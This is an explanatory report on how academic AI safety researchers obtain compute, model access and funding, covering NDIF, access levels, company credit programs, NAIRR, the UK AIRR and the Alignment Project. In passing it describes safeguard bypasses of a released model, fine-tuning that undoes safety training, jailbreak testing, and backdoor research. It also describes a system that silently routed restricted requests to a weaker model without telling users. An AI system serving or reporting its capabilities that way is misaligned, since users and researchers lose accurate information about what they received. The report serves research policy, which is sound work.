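The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a four-year, $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024. The grant ends in April 2028 and averages $2.25 million a year, less than 4% of the yearly pay in Meta's reported offer to one researcher. NSF had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal grant record.

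Universities usually lack engineers, but NDIF lists three software engineers on its team, alongside Bau, four other professors and an outreach manager. The GPUs it uses belong to Delta, a supercomputing system at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The project also has support from NAIRR, the national program for sharing AI computing.

*Cracking open AI's black box*, NDIF's home page as of June 2026, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. These 32 GPUs are fewer than the 64 that originally trained Pythia-1B. The page marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the larger Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm." In computing, these words usually distinguish what is ready for immediate use from what needs a short time to load. The H200 server has about 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B, but not together with DeepSeek R1, which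 has 671 billion parameters.

None of the four models was new by then. The Llama models dated from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, and DeepSeek had since released V4. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, well beyond what the H200 server has. NDIF gives academics access to much larger models than they could run themselves, but the most prominent models it hosts are well behind the leading open-weight models.

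The service is free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run experiments through a website called Workbench. NDIF also offers workshops and teaching materials with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NDIF doesn't publish a count of active users. Its online discussion group has more than 1,200 members, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* mentions over 100 universities and labs. According to its home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, while its research page lists 32 as research using NDIF. Much of the difference may come from groups that ran NNsight on their own GPUs, which would mean the free software has reached more researchers than the shared hardware.

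Much of this research isn't specifically about safety. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster from the project, mentions studies of how models represent concepts in different languages, reason about people's beliefs and process sentences. Such studies may eventually help people check models for deception or dangerous knowledge, but as with DPO, it is debatable whether they count as safety research.

### Closed models

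NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so academics can't use it to study the internals of GPT or Claude. Companies keep the weights of such models private for commercial and security reasons, and sharing GPUs doesn't give researchers access to them.

Bau's 2024 memo proposes using the same interface for closed models. Each model's developer would keep the weights on its own servers or place them with a neutral host. Researchers would send intervention graphs and receive selected activations, gradients or other results, without possessing the model. NSF's service could be the first neutral host. Businesses that adapt a model might also prefer a neutral host, because they may not want to give their training data to a developer that could compete with them.

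To prevent theft, the host would forbid users from extracting the weights and would limit how much they could download. Suppose a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and the host lets all users together download five gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would use up the entire shared allowance for 400 days, giving the host a long time to notice. Legitimate experiments need far less data because most of the calculation happens on the server.

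Bau argues that this would also be safer than publishing the weights. After Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make child sexual abuse material, and the company couldn't recall the copies. A host could update or withdraw a model.

A download limit protects the weights better than it protects other secrets. Researchers could learn how a model works from small amounts of data and publish what they found, which is the purpose of the research but might also help a competitor. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that access to internals can also help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Even with the interface, a company would have to decide whom to admit and which results they could publish.

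No frontier developer appears to have adopted the proposal. In April 2026, NDIF's FAQ still described ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services whose internal computations users can't observe or change. The technology is probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic had built Garçon for its own researchers by 2021.

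## Access to company models

NDIF can't host GPT, Claude or Gemini, so academics who study these models depend on whatever access the developers sell or give away. Usually that means API access, sometimes with free credit. Researchers can learn a lot from a model's answers alone, but many safety questions require more access.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes levels of model access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. The paper also uses "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and tested the model. The table divides these categories further and gives one safety question for each.

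| Access | What the researcher gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | The model's answers | Does the model still refuse a dangerous request when the user rewords it? |
| Probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | How close did the model come to answering a request it refused? |
| Fine-tuning | A version trained further on the researcher's examples | Does the model still have a dangerous ability that safety training seemed to remove? |
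| Internal states | Activations and gradients | Does the model represent the user's political views, which it would need in order to flatter them? |
| Full weights | A copy of the model | What could a thief do with the model, without the company's filters and monitoring? |
| Training data and records | The text, code and internal test results behind the model | Had the model already seen a benchmark's questions and answers? |

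Having the weights doesn't give a researcher the training data, and a company can offer fine-tuning without revealing any internal states. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning this way for years, but in May 2026 it told developers that existing customers could start new training runs until January 6, 2027, and that nobody could after that, according to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Anthropic's own API doesn't offer fine-tuning. Academics are therefore losing one of the few ways to test a leading closed model beyond reading its answers.

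### Why outputs are not enough

A researcher can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but failing to find one proves little. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservative and liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and report that none showed pandering. With access to internal states, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than the conversations provide, though a classifier may also fail because the auditor chose the wrong kind.

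An API user also tests the whole product. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because they could then run the model without the filter. A developer that knows which tests an auditor will use can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

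White-box access also makes searching for failures more efficient, because it gives researchers the gradients that many black-box attacks need a large number of queries to estimate. Training data can reveal problems that no search would find. Outside researchers were able to discover child sexual abuse material in widely used image datasets only because the datasets were open.

Several of the 2024 paper's authors audit models or build interpretability tools, so they would benefit from the access they recommend. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because outputs show how a system will behave in practice, the same test works on any model, and the company risks less than with deeper access. The two papers are compatible. Outputs are enough to show that a model gives dangerous advice, but showing that it never would takes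 more evidence, which today's interpretability tools can't fully supply even with access to the weights.

### What the companies offer

Three frontier developers run programs for academics. The table relies on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, announcements and help pages from Anthropic, and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

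| Program | Who can apply | Support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI, July 2026) | Researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity | A free year of ChatGPT, including its strongest public models |
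| External Researcher Access Program (Anthropic) | AI safety and alignment researchers | Free API credits |
| AI for Science (Anthropic) | Researchers with a scientific project | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project |
| Claude team plan for scientists (Anthropic) | Lab heads at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can add their researchers | A year of Claude, free or at $15 a month for higher limits; 10,000 places at first |
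| Gemini Academic Program (Google) | Faculty, staff and PhD students | API credits and permission to send more requests |

OpenAI's $1,000 program is the one most clearly meant for safety research. Its listed interests include alignment, misuse, robustness and how models work "mechanistically," but the credits buy only answers from public models, so a researcher would have to infer the mechanism from those answers. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so a PhD student who just misses a review can wait more than four months.

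The $1,000 is enough for small experiments. It would cover six runs of Cybench under the original limits with a model priced like Claude Opus 4.1, at a cost of at most $144 per run. But it is less than a quarter of the $4,400 that the Princeton team spent on average per model in its agent tests. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that soaring compute costs were squeezing the researchers who evaluate frontier models.

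Companies can spend far more than academics on finding out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on model use for each result, the equivalent of 100 full grants from OpenAI's program. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so a typical university group couldn't have tested it. Even with access, a group with $1,000 could have reasonably concluded that the model couldn't find these attacks.

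OpenAI's newer offer is larger, but Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that it is for science and mathematics in general, not for people who study AI itself, and that it doesn't include model weights or training data. OpenAI planned to start with 10,000 people in the summer of 2026 and reach 100,000 through 2027. Each gets roughly the equivalent of a $200-a-month subscription, which is worth $2,400 a year, more than twice the maximum safety grant.

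A safety group could use the subscription to write code or search the literature, which would help with the shortage of engineers. It is less useful for studying the model, because experiments often require thousands of prompts under fixed settings, which researchers normally send through an API. The requirement for high research activity would probably exclude people like the liberal arts college professor with four RTX 3090s.

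Anthropic also offers its largest published sums to people who use AI for science. Its AI for Science program used to focus on biology and offer up to $20,000 for six months. It now offers up to $50,000 and is open to scientists in other fields. Anthropic has a separate program for safety researchers, the External Researcher Access Program, which excludes nonpublic models. Google's priorities for awarding credits include evaluations and benchmarks, such as safety tests, but it doesn't advertise an amount and can withdraw the credits at its discretion. Google has separately offered PhD students up to $1,000 in cloud computing credits.

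### Permission to break the rules

Free credits come with the company's usual terms of service, which cause trouble for anyone studying how models fail. Researchers can't test whether a model will help with a crime without asking it to. Anthropic calls such red-teaming crucial for AI safety but doesn't exempt participants in its AI for Science program from its usage policy. If too many of a group's prompts break the rules, Anthropic treats the group like any other customer. OpenAI also applies its usual policies, and invites safety researchers to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. A group that studies jailbreaks thoroughly is therefore more likely to lose its account than one that studies them superficially.

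The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, has proposed a safe harbor that would protect researchers who test models in good faith from losing their accounts or facing legal action. The Federation objects that companies forbid outsiders to check whether jailbreaks could threaten national security. Companies do their own red-teaming, but they don't release reproducible evaluations, so neither the government nor independent researchers can validate the results.

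Companies reasonably worry that a promise to tolerate researchers' prompts, which can look exactly like a criminal's, would attract people who only pretend to do research. A workable safe harbor would probably need identity checks and rules for reporting dangerous findings. Universities could vouch for their staff, which would make identity checks easier for academics than for independent researchers. But a company that decided alone who qualified could still exclude its critics.

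### Three weeks without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on June 9, 2026. It had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic had also limited its help with building frontier language models. Examples of this work in Fable's system card include pre-training pipelines and AI chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it was concerned that models could speed up their own development. Critics suspected that the company wanted to avoid helping competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

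At first, when someone asked for restricted help, Anthropic's system sent the request to a less capable model without telling the user. For research this is worse than a refusal, because a group measuring how well Fable could do AI research might have published the weaker model's score as Fable's. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who had led work on open models at Ai2, told readers the company looked "anti-science."

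Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert wanted the company to also give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards, though he accepted that it might first need to check who they were.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source at Anthropic who said that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. A written order that afternoon barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's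 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic argued that the bypass revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, essentially Fable without the strict safeguards, too dangerous for general release, so an easy way around those safeguards would be a serious problem.

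The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes new safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before. A security researcher who had tested Fable in June couldn't repeat those tests under the same conditions in July.

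Nobody appears to have counted the academic projects that the suspension interrupted, but there were probably few, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order against a model that laboratories had used for a year would disrupt much more research. The nationality rule would also have been awkward for universities if Anthropic had been able to enforce it person by person, because an American professor could have used Fable while a foreign PhD student in the same group could not.

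### Papers that relied on unofficial APIs

Some researchers can't buy official access. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and the company programs don't cover unsupported countries. Resellers offer these researchers what *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. These services claim to pass requests on to a well-known model, often at a discount, but the buyer can't see which model produces the answers.

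The team, based mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, began with the code published with papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services. In total it found 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that relied on them. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where companies restrict access.

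Zhang and colleagues then bought access to eight models from each of three popular shadow APIs and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. In one jailbreak test, the same model scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A safety researcher who used a shadow API would have concluded that the model was harder to misuse than it was.

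To identify the models, the team sent each service a standard set of prompts and compared the replies with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed this test. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In trials on models whose identity the team knew, the test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, so false alarms could explain perhaps one of the 11 failures.

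Not every mismatch was a cheaper substitute. Two services seemed to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who had ordered Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services, even though its medical score had fallen by more than half. Something other than a model swap may have caused that fall, but the team couldn't establish what.

The study doesn't show how many of the 187 papers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the papers' experiments, they tested only three of the 17 services, and a service can change its models at any time. Because models can change and four of the services have already shut down, readers can no longer check many of the results. The team recommends that authors disclose which service they used and verify the model where possible, which would be a small burden compared with retracting a paper.

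### Why companies keep the weights

OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, and some of the evidence that Casper and colleagues collected supports this claim. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. Anyone with the weights could do this, and the developer couldn't recall the copies. The weights are also a trade secret that costs a great deal to produce. But the fine-tuning result is equally a reason to let outsiders test the model, because a company that has underestimated what a stolen copy could do may not protect the weights well enough.

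Researchers' main objection is that they can't reproduce work on a model that its owner may change or withdraw. They also worry about their independence, because the company decides who gets access, which models they can test and whether to renew their credits. A group that depends on the company may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. Google has lobbied for limits on outside scrutiny. In 2021 it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

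They propose several compromises that would keep the weights on the company's computers:

- Auditors could run their own analyses through a special API, much as researchers do with open-weight models on NDIF. The company would have to check what it returned, because someone could use certain internal values to reconstruct the weights.
- Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company, which would run them on the real one.
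- Auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities.

Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level companies already accept from their own employees, who also know secrets and often leave for competitors. The secure room would suit a few professional auditors better than a PhD student who changes the experiment every day. An API would be more useful to universities, but it is the hardest of the three to make both flexible and secure. Companies have little incentive to pay for any of this unless the law requires it.

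### Open-weight models as a substitute

A group using an open-weight model can skip most of these negotiations. It can fine-tune the model, examine its internal states and attack it without risking an account ban. It can also keep the exact version it used, and no government order can switch off a copy on the group's own server. Stanford's DPO experiments and the fact-editing work on GPT-2 XL both depended on open weights.

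Discoveries about open models sometimes apply to closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by optimizing them against open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones. A university group can run the optimization on its own GPUs and use a small amount of API credit for the final test. However, an attack's failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the closed model is safe. Researchers also can't use open models to measure how well a company's filters and monitoring work.

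How well open models can substitute for company models depends partly on how far they lag behind. In a June 2026 article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed that the lag was less than a year. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro had suggested a lag of about eight months, and DeepSeek's own tests had suggested about two. For cybersecurity, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models. The lag probably varies with the skill and the test.

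Even an eight-month delay can matter a great deal, since Anthropic's models went from 38% to 100% on Cybench in nine months. Academics who wait for an open model with a new dangerous ability may be able to study it in more depth than any API allows, but people will already have been using closed models with that ability for months. The delay matters less for research on general questions, such as why safety training is so easy to undo, because much weaker models have the same problem.

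Most open-weight releases also leave out the training data. Ai2's Olmo models include it, which makes them unusually useful for tracing a behavior back to the text that caused it, but they are much smaller than the leading models. For a group with four GPUs, a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro is a practical alternative to a closed API only if somebody else provides the hardware.

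## Shared national computing: NAIRR and the UK AI Research Resource

A group that can't afford the hardware for a large open-weight model may be able to get free computer time through a government's national research cloud. These clouds sometimes also give researchers free credit for company models. The US cloud is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads, and the UK's is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a small set of publicly funded supercomputers.

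### How NAIRR allocates computing time

Most of NAIRR's hardware belongs to federally funded university supercomputing centers. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100-class GPUs at five centers, along with many older chips and some experimental AI processors. Researchers outside NAIRR also use some of these machines, so NAIRR gets only part of the computing time on them.

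Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic contribute cloud computing, software and credit for their models. These donations can stop. In January 2026 the list marked the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", as a similar list had four months earlier.

Universities, nonprofits and government laboratories in the United States may apply, as may startups and small businesses with federal grants. Everyone on the project must work in the country, but few of the resources require US citizenship, so a foreign PhD student can usually work on the same machine as an American professor. An application goes through these steps:

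1. The group submits a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of the GPU-hours, storage or credit it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider the project's fit with NAIRR's priorities, the team's experience and whether the calculation makes sense.
3. A committee with a representative from every supplier matches the accepted projects to resources. It may offer less than the group requested, or a different machine.
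4. The group gets an answer within three months and then spends one to three weeks getting set up.
5. It has 12 months to use the allocation and must make the results public.

Reviewers care a great deal about how applicants calculate the computing time they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents a request for 50,000 GPU-hours as a good model. The request describes 200 training runs, each taking about 500 hours on an A100, and moves half of the work to another type of chip. A weaker request asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. It cites earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours but doesn't show how many more the group plans to run.

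Another model request is for $16,000 of OpenAI credit, 16 times the maximum in OpenAI's own program for researchers. (Its monthly cost is slightly wrong. The prices it lists come to $1,375, not $1,335.)

A group that has never used a large machine will struggle to estimate its needs or show experience at that scale. NAIRR therefore added start-up allocations, which provide up to three months on one resource and are decided within two weeks. Full requests have no fixed upper limit, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, so a professor who wins 50,000 GPU-hours still needs a grant to pay the student who will use them.

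The matching committee also creates a problem for safety researchers, because a company could see a proposal to look for faults in its models. Applicants can ask to keep their proposals hidden from nongovernment suppliers only if all the resources they request are government-funded.

### From pilot to operations center

A 2020 law set up a task force to plan NAIRR, and the task force's final report, in January 2023, suggested starting with a pilot. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch one. The two-year pilot opened in January 2024. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that the pilot had made more than 150 awards by October 2024.

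By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 NAIRR research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The counts of 800 and 900 are consistent, since NAIRR also supports university courses.

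The same announcement introduced the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF awarded the operations center $35 million over five years. It will run a single website for applications, coordinate the suppliers, train users and gradually take over the pilot's work.

None of this money is for GPUs. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals, rules out spending it on buying or running the computers that researchers use, on research, or on competitions to fund new resources. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five. NAIRR now has stable management, but its computing power still depends on other budgets and on donations.

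One of those budgets, NSF's current award for ACCESS, ends in 2027. ACCESS is an older program that allocates time on many of the same supercomputers. Allen and Taufer ask whether the new arrangements will reach researchers at poorer institutions and whether those researchers will know how to use them. NSF is also investing in new machines. Bates writes that Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas due to start operating in 2026, will have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system at the time.

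Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish it in law, passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no later action on the House bill as of early September. The unanimous vote suggests bipartisan support, but the bill still needs to pass both chambers. Even if it became law, Congress would have to fund NAIRR every year.

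### A million GPU-hours for 800 projects

NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud computing company, had promised NAIRR one million H100 GPU-hours, equal to 114 H100s running nonstop for a year. The 300 H100s that Princeton ordered in 2024 could supply as many GPU-hours in less than five months.

If NAIRR divided the donation evenly among 800 projects, each would get 1,250 GPU-hours, or eight H100s for about six and a half days. In practice it doesn't; projects request very different amounts, and many use other machines.

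The Brown University team estimates that training Pythia-1B takes four days on eight H100s, or 768 GPU-hours. An even share would therefore cover one such run, but not the two a group needs to compare different training data. If everything worked the first time, the share would barely cover the Swiss Apertus project's online DPO run for its eight-billion-parameter model, which took at most 1,152 GPU-hours.

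The whole donation would be enough for about 1,300 training runs of Pythia-1B. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 times as many parameters, so training a model of that size on the same amount of text at the same efficiency would take roughly 310,000 H100-hours. The donation would cover three such runs, and companies train their largest models on far more text.

Allocations can be much larger than an even share. Two safety-related projects received 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, the Illinois system that NDIF also uses. The larger allocation would run the typical academic's four GPUs continuously for 17 months.

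### Safety projects on NAIRR

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI," including interpretability, resistance to adversarial attacks, and ways to ensure that models meet safety guarantees. NAIRR supported 35 projects in that round, 27 on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

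The current priorities still include "interpretability, security and trust," but these share an item with AI methods for scientific discovery. Other priorities include automation, combining AI with simulations, and training the workforce. Safety groups can apply, but they now compete with a much wider range of projects.

Nobody appears to have counted NAIRR's safety projects. NAIRR's website lists each award with its title, abstract and resources, so a count would require reading hundreds of abstracts and deciding which ones qualify. Deciding is hard because a project on medical imaging may test robustness, while one with "trustworthy" in its title may mainly improve accuracy. The projects that NAIRR featured on its home page in March 2026 included one on backdoor attacks, which plant hidden behavior in a model, and one on security problems in models that write code (Longterm Wiki's *NSF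 National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a copy of the page).

The project with 50,000 GPU-hours is at New York University, where Chinmay Hegde leads work on models that process both images and text. According to NYU Tandon, the team wants to edit a model's weights so that it follows safety rules, without retraining the whole model. Possible uses include self-driving vehicles in construction and mining. The approach resembles the ROME method for editing facts, but a safety rule has to hold in many more situations than a single fact does. The university announced the plan when the project began, and no published result appears to be clearly tied to the allocation.

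The University of Utah received 20,000 hours for a group that studies compressed language models, which need less memory and cost less to run. The group is testing whether compression makes models less accurate, robust or trustworthy. The answer would matter to other university groups, many of which can run a large model only in compressed form. Bates describes this work as a first step and doesn't report any findings.

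### The UK AI Research Resource

Britain has concentrated its computing power in fewer places. The government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, lists two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with a CPU. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Another government page, *AI Research Resource*, lists Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn.

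Isambard-AI has about four times as many H100-class GPUs as the five American centers on NAIRR's list combined. It is still small by company standards, since Meta said it would buy about 64 times as many chips in 2024. The UK government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. It has committed another £1 billion to make the country's public AI computing capacity 20 times as large by then.

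Researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. The table combines the government guidance with Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The last column shows how many GPUs would have to run nonstop to use the maximum allocation before it expires.

| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at universities, companies and other UK organizations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
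| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organizations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Teams from universities, companies and other UK organizations | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
| AI Open Access (fixed deadlines) | UK researchers working on "AI for Science" priorities | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 160 |

A Gateway award would only modestly increase total capacity for an academic group that already has four A100s, though the GPUs are faster and the group can use many of them at once. The largest AI Open Access award, at 1.4 million GPU-hours, could give one project more than Voltage Park gave to all of NAIRR.

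None of the four routes sets aside time for AI safety. The priorities for AI Open Access are materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven scientific discovery. Safety research isn't on the list, though a safety group might be able to argue that its work fits the last category. Gateway has no such list and accepts fundamental research, so it is the easier route for safety work. Some safety grants also include computing time.

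University groups compete with startups for these machines. A small company can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through Rapid Access, twice the Gateway limit, and can also apply through Gateway. NAIRR also admits startups, but only those with federal grants. The British limits apply to single projects and don't show how much of the total time goes to companies. If few startups apply, universities may lose very little time to them.

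It is also hard to tell how long applicants wait or how many UKRI turns away. Isambard's guidance promises prompt decisions on Gateway and Rapid Access applications, but neither it nor the government guidance gives figures.

Reviewing applications could become a bottleneck as the machines grow. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at seven British organizations that run or fund research computing, including officials responsible for AIRR. They concluded that manual review limits growth more than hardware does. Some services take months to allocate time, and one round of reviews can take 60 to 100 person-hours. Most of the details come from older services for other sciences, so AIRR may be faster. For the Innovator route, UKRI tried having applicants review each other's proposals.

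### Long runs and the people to manage them

The biggest benefit for safety research is that a group can train several models of a useful size and compare them. Training Pythia-6.9B takes 170 days on four A100s, or about 16,300 GPU-hours. Training it twice, once with dangerous material in the training text and once without, would take almost a year on those GPUs. An allocation of 50,000 A100 GPU-hours would cover both runs and leave about 17,000 GPU-hours for mistakes and tests. On 64 GPUs, the two runs would take about three weeks if the group could use all the extra GPUs efficiently.

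On a shared machine, a group can't simply take over 64 GPUs for three weeks, because a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run and when. Researchers tell it how many GPUs they need and for how long, and it stops any job that exceeds its time. Requesting extra time makes this less likely but usually means a longer wait, because a longer reservation is harder to fit in. Long training runs therefore have to save their progress regularly so they can continue after an interruption. Someone has to write and test the code for this, and also split the model across the GPUs.

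Most services count reserved time as used, even if the GPUs do nothing. A student who reserves 64 GPUs and spends an hour looking for a bug has used 64 GPU-hours. Interactive sessions, which are convenient for exploring a model's activations, are wasteful for the same reason. Zachariadis and colleagues also point out that operators can't say how much useful work their machines do, because they record only what people reserved.

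National machines aren't always full, though spare time on them doesn't help a group that lacks the skills to use it. When Zachariadis and colleagues replayed jobs from Anvil, a university supercomputer in Indiana that now supplies NAIRR, the jobs used only about a quarter of its capacity. The data come from 2022 and 2023, before NAIRR opened and before the current demand for AI chips, so a queue for H100s today could be very different.

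Zachariadis and colleagues report that early-career researchers without local software engineers face some of the greatest difficulties. They also surveyed ten people, mostly system managers and engineers who help researchers use such machines. The survey is too small to measure how common the problem is, but it is consistent with the wider shortage of engineers at universities. Some centers offer help, including the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which started a program of extra support for 30 NAIRR projects. The new operations center will also provide training and documentation, but a course on using the scheduler can't replace an engineer who can spend six months on one experiment.

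UKRI deals with inexperience partly by testing applicants. It expected Innovator applicants to have used a smaller award first. For those who hadn't, the first month was a trial, and UKRI held back the full allocation until they had shown that their plan worked. This protects an expensive machine from badly prepared jobs, but it also favors groups that already have engineers.

National clouds are most useful for experiments on open-weight models and for training models from scratch. With 50,000 GPU-hours and a good engineer, a group can answer questions in these areas that it couldn't answer with four GPUs. For closed models, NAIRR can offer only API credit, and more computing time doesn't give researchers access to the models' internals.

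## Grants: the Alignment Project and other funders

Academics who win time on a national supercomputer still need money for salaries, and most of it comes from grants. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs one of the largest recent funds for AI safety, the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, foundations and AI companies.

### What the Alignment Project offers

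The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, UKRI, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government institute joined in February 2026, which brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

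Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get cloud computing and API credits. Amazon is contributing up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). An even split among 60 projects would give each about £83,000. At the long-term A100 rate the Brown University team found at Amazon in 2024, that would buy roughly 60,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than New York University's large NAIRR allocation. Theorists need far less than an even share, which leaves more for experiments.

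The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out terms that partly suit universities. The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries, and the recipient owns any resulting intellectual property. But the recommended length is four to six months for projects that the institute pays for directly and six to 24 months for the rest, while a PhD takes several years. PhD students usually can't lead a project, because the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the university. If the lead applicant moves to another university, the agreement ends.

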